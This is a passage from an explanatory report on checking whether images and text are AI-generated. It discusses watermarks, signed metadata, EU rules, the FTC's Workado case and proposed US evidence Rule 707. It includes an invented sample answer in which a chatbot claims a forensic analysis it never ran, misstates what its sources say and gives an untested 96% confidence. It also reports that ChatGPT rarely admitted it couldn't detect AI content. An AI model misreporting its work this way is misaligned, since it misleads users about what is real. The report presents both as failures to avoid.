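The figures in the accuracy row come from Ali's test of Hive Moderation's detector. They apply only to pictures from one OpenAI generator, so a complete statement would name that generator.

The value of a signed statement depends partly on what the signer could know. Even a camera's signature can mislead, as Nikon's did. A verifier can report who signed a file and what the signer stated without guaranteeing that the statement is true.

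A missing label is no better as evidence than a missing watermark. The EU requires a visible label on AI-written text that informs the public about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. As The Next Web points out, a newspaper may therefore legally publish a wholly AI-written article without a label. The software that wrote the article should still have watermarked it, but most readers and chatbots can't check for the watermark.

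People need evidence beyond a watermark to name the person who made an image. Reporters identified the creator of the fake pictures of Elizaldy Co by tracing his post and speaking to him. The people who shared the pictures without a label did more to mislead the public than he did, and no watermark would have identified them or their motives.

A text watermark can also lead to an unfair accusation. A student who writes an essay in Polish and has Claude translate it will hand in fully watermarked text. Whether that breaks the rules depends on the school. Monash Lens' *It’s not cheating, it’s quiet efficiency* raises the worry that people will treat any watermark as a sign of wrongdoing, while those who know how to remove one escape suspicion. A verifier can report that a watermark is present, but it has no basis for concluding that the student cheated.

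### A poor answer and a better one

In this invented case, a user uploads a screenshot of a picture that seems to show a collapsed footbridge and asks whether it is real. The verifier finds no C2PA manifest, and OpenAI's detector reports no watermark. A search finds three local news pages reporting that the council closed the bridge on Tuesday because of flood damage. None mentions a collapse or includes the picture, and all three quote the same council statement.

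A poor answer would be:

> Yes, this photo is authentic. It contains no AI watermark or metadata, and forensic analysis shows natural lighting and realistic debris. Several news outlets have confirmed the collapse. I am 96% confident.

Almost everything in it is wrong or unsupported. The missing marks can't establish that the picture is authentic, especially in a screenshot, which would have lost any metadata. The model used no forensic tool, so its "forensic analysis" was just looking at the picture. The news pages confirm damage and a closure but not a collapse, and they amount to one source. The 96% figure didn't come from any test.

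A better answer would be:

> I can't tell whether this picture is genuine. The council closed the bridge on Tuesday after flood damage, according to a statement quoted by three local news sites. None of them reports a collapse or shows this picture. I found no signed metadata and no OpenAI watermark, but you can't conclude much from that, because a screenshot loses its metadata and I couldn't check for other companies' watermarks. I wouldn't share this as proof of a collapse. The council can tell you whether the bridge is still standing, and the person who posted the picture may have the original file.

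This answer deals separately with what happened to the bridge, where the picture came from and which marks the verifier looked for. It also suggests asking the council, which might settle what the user most wants to know even if nobody ever traces the picture.

If OpenAI's detector had found a watermark, the second paragraph would need to change: "OpenAI's detector found its watermark, so someone probably generated or edited at least part of this picture with OpenAI's tools." The first paragraph's account of the closure would stay the same, because the flood damage is real even if the picture is fake. If the user wanted only one sentence, the verifier could write: "The bridge is closed, but I found nothing to show that it collapsed or that this picture is genuine."

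### Whether to show people weak signals

Microsoft's researchers suggested that public tools show only high-confidence results and leave weaker signals to forensic specialists. A high-confidence result requires a manifest whose hash matches the file. The reason for the restriction, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft's research argues AI media authentication doesn't work reliably*, is that unreliable results could create more confusion than clarity. Reversal attacks strengthen the argument for it, because a trivial AI edit can get a genuine photograph flagged.

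But journalists mostly work with copies that this rule would exclude, such as pictures from X or a messaging app. Public watermark checks still helped expose the fake pictures of Mitch McConnell and Nicolás Maduro. A local newspaper reporter may need such a result within an hour and have no forensic specialist to ask, so whether Microsoft's proposal would harm journalism depends partly on who counts as a specialist.

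The EU Code lets companies restrict access to text watermark and forensic results, but counts journalists and fact-checkers among the experts who may see them. For pictures that the public may come across, it requires a public detector for each kind of mark, including watermarks. Microsoft has signed the Code, so its public detector would have to report a watermark even when no matching manifest exists. Microsoft's own researchers would not show the public that result. According to The Decoder, Microsoft did not commit to following its researchers' recommendations when MIT Technology Review asked.

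A further objection is that constant abstention helps people who deny genuine evidence, which is another form of the liar's dividend. If a tool returns "no conclusion" for nearly every picture, real or fake, that result is uninformative about any one of them. Someone who wants to discredit a real photograph can still say that "even the official checker couldn't verify this".

Showing weak signals would only partly solve this problem. The genuine photograph of freshly dug graves in Minab had no AI watermark, but a report that a tool had found none would not have proved the photograph genuine. A verifier can decline to judge a file and still report what is known about the event. In this case, it could have cited Alt News's map comparison even if every check of the file had been inconclusive.

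Chatbots are currently more likely to abstain too little than too much. In NewsGuard's audit, ChatGPT failed to recognise most of the fake videos without a logo, but it admitted in only 2.5% of tests that it couldn't detect AI content.

The dispute is partly about how people interpret a result, which can be tested. If most users correctly understand "watermark found, but I can't tell how much AI changed", there is little reason to hide it, but if most take it to mean "fake", Microsoft's rule looks much better. The Code suggests, but doesn't require, that companies study whether people understand their results.

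### Accuracy claims and the Workado order

In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought a case against Workado for advertising its AI text detector as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that independent testing found it only 53% accurate on general-purpose text. Random guessing would score about 50% if half of the test texts were AI-written. Workado had told customers that its developers used a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but the FTC's complaint alleged that the detector's model was trained to classify only academic writing effectively.

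The final order, in August 2025, allows Workado to make claims about how well its detectors work only if the claims are not misleading and the company has reliable evidence for them at the time. It also requires Workado to keep that evidence and notify customers of the settlement. No court tested the allegations because Workado settled, and the order binds only that company. But other detector companies are subject to the same law on deceptive advertising, so the FTC may challenge similar claims from them.

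A figure like 98% accuracy can be correct for one kind of text and badly misleading for another. Even a detector that never flags anything is 98% accurate on a test where 2% of the texts are AI-written. Accuracy also depends on the detector and on whether someone is trying to fool it. The Decoder's summary of the Microsoft study gives about 95% accuracy for proprietary deepfake detectors when nobody tries to fool them, under 70% for freely available ones, and under 30% for some detectors under a sophisticated attack.

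An honest accuracy claim therefore gives the false alarm rate and the miss rate separately and describes the test: what kind of content, from which generators, how recently, and whether anyone had edited it first. For similar reasons, the Code calls for signatories to measure errors across content of different lengths, sizes and subjects. A "96% confident" in a chatbot's answer is the same kind of claim as Workado's, and usually no test supports it.

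### Machine-generated evidence in US courts

US federal courts have no special rule for AI-generated evidence, and are unlikely to get one soon. The committee that drafts changes to the evidence rules proposed Rule 707 for cases in which a party offers a machine's conclusion without calling an expert. The machine's output would have to meet the same requirements as an expert's testimony, according to Law360, a legal news service. The judge would ask whether the output helps to decide the case, rests on enough data, and comes from reliable methods reliably applied to the facts. The proposal exempts "basic scientific instruments".

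A forensic detector's conclusion that a photograph is AI-made would likely fall under this rule, because a human expert could give the same opinion. It is less clear whether a watermark decoder would count as a basic instrument. The decoder returns a measurement, but someone has to choose a threshold and know the false alarm rate to interpret it.

The proposal was open to public comment from August 2025 to February 2026. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) heard testimony at two hearings and received more than 70 written comments. One group of trial lawyers argued that the rule was too broad, according to the law firm Proskauer. In May 2026 the committee decided not to advance the rule, and in June its parent committee sent the rule back for revision and further study. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking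 effect.

Deepfakes raise a different issue from Rule 707, which concerns the reliability of a machine's openly presented conclusion. A deepfake is a fake picture or recording that someone passes off as genuine. By May the advisory committee had worked on a possible amendment about deepfakes at six meetings, and that too remains under study.

For now, the ordinary rules of evidence apply. A party who offers a photograph must produce enough evidence for a jury to find that it is what the party claims, often by calling someone who was at the scene. A chatbot's statement that the photograph "looks authentic" can't replace that witness, because nobody can cross-examine the chatbot and it may give a different answer if asked again.

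A lawyer who wants to use a detector's result will be in a stronger position with a record of the exact file, the tool and its version, the time, the result and the tool's known error rates. The signed results that the EU Code requires would supply several of these items. An expert could explain the rest and answer questions about it.
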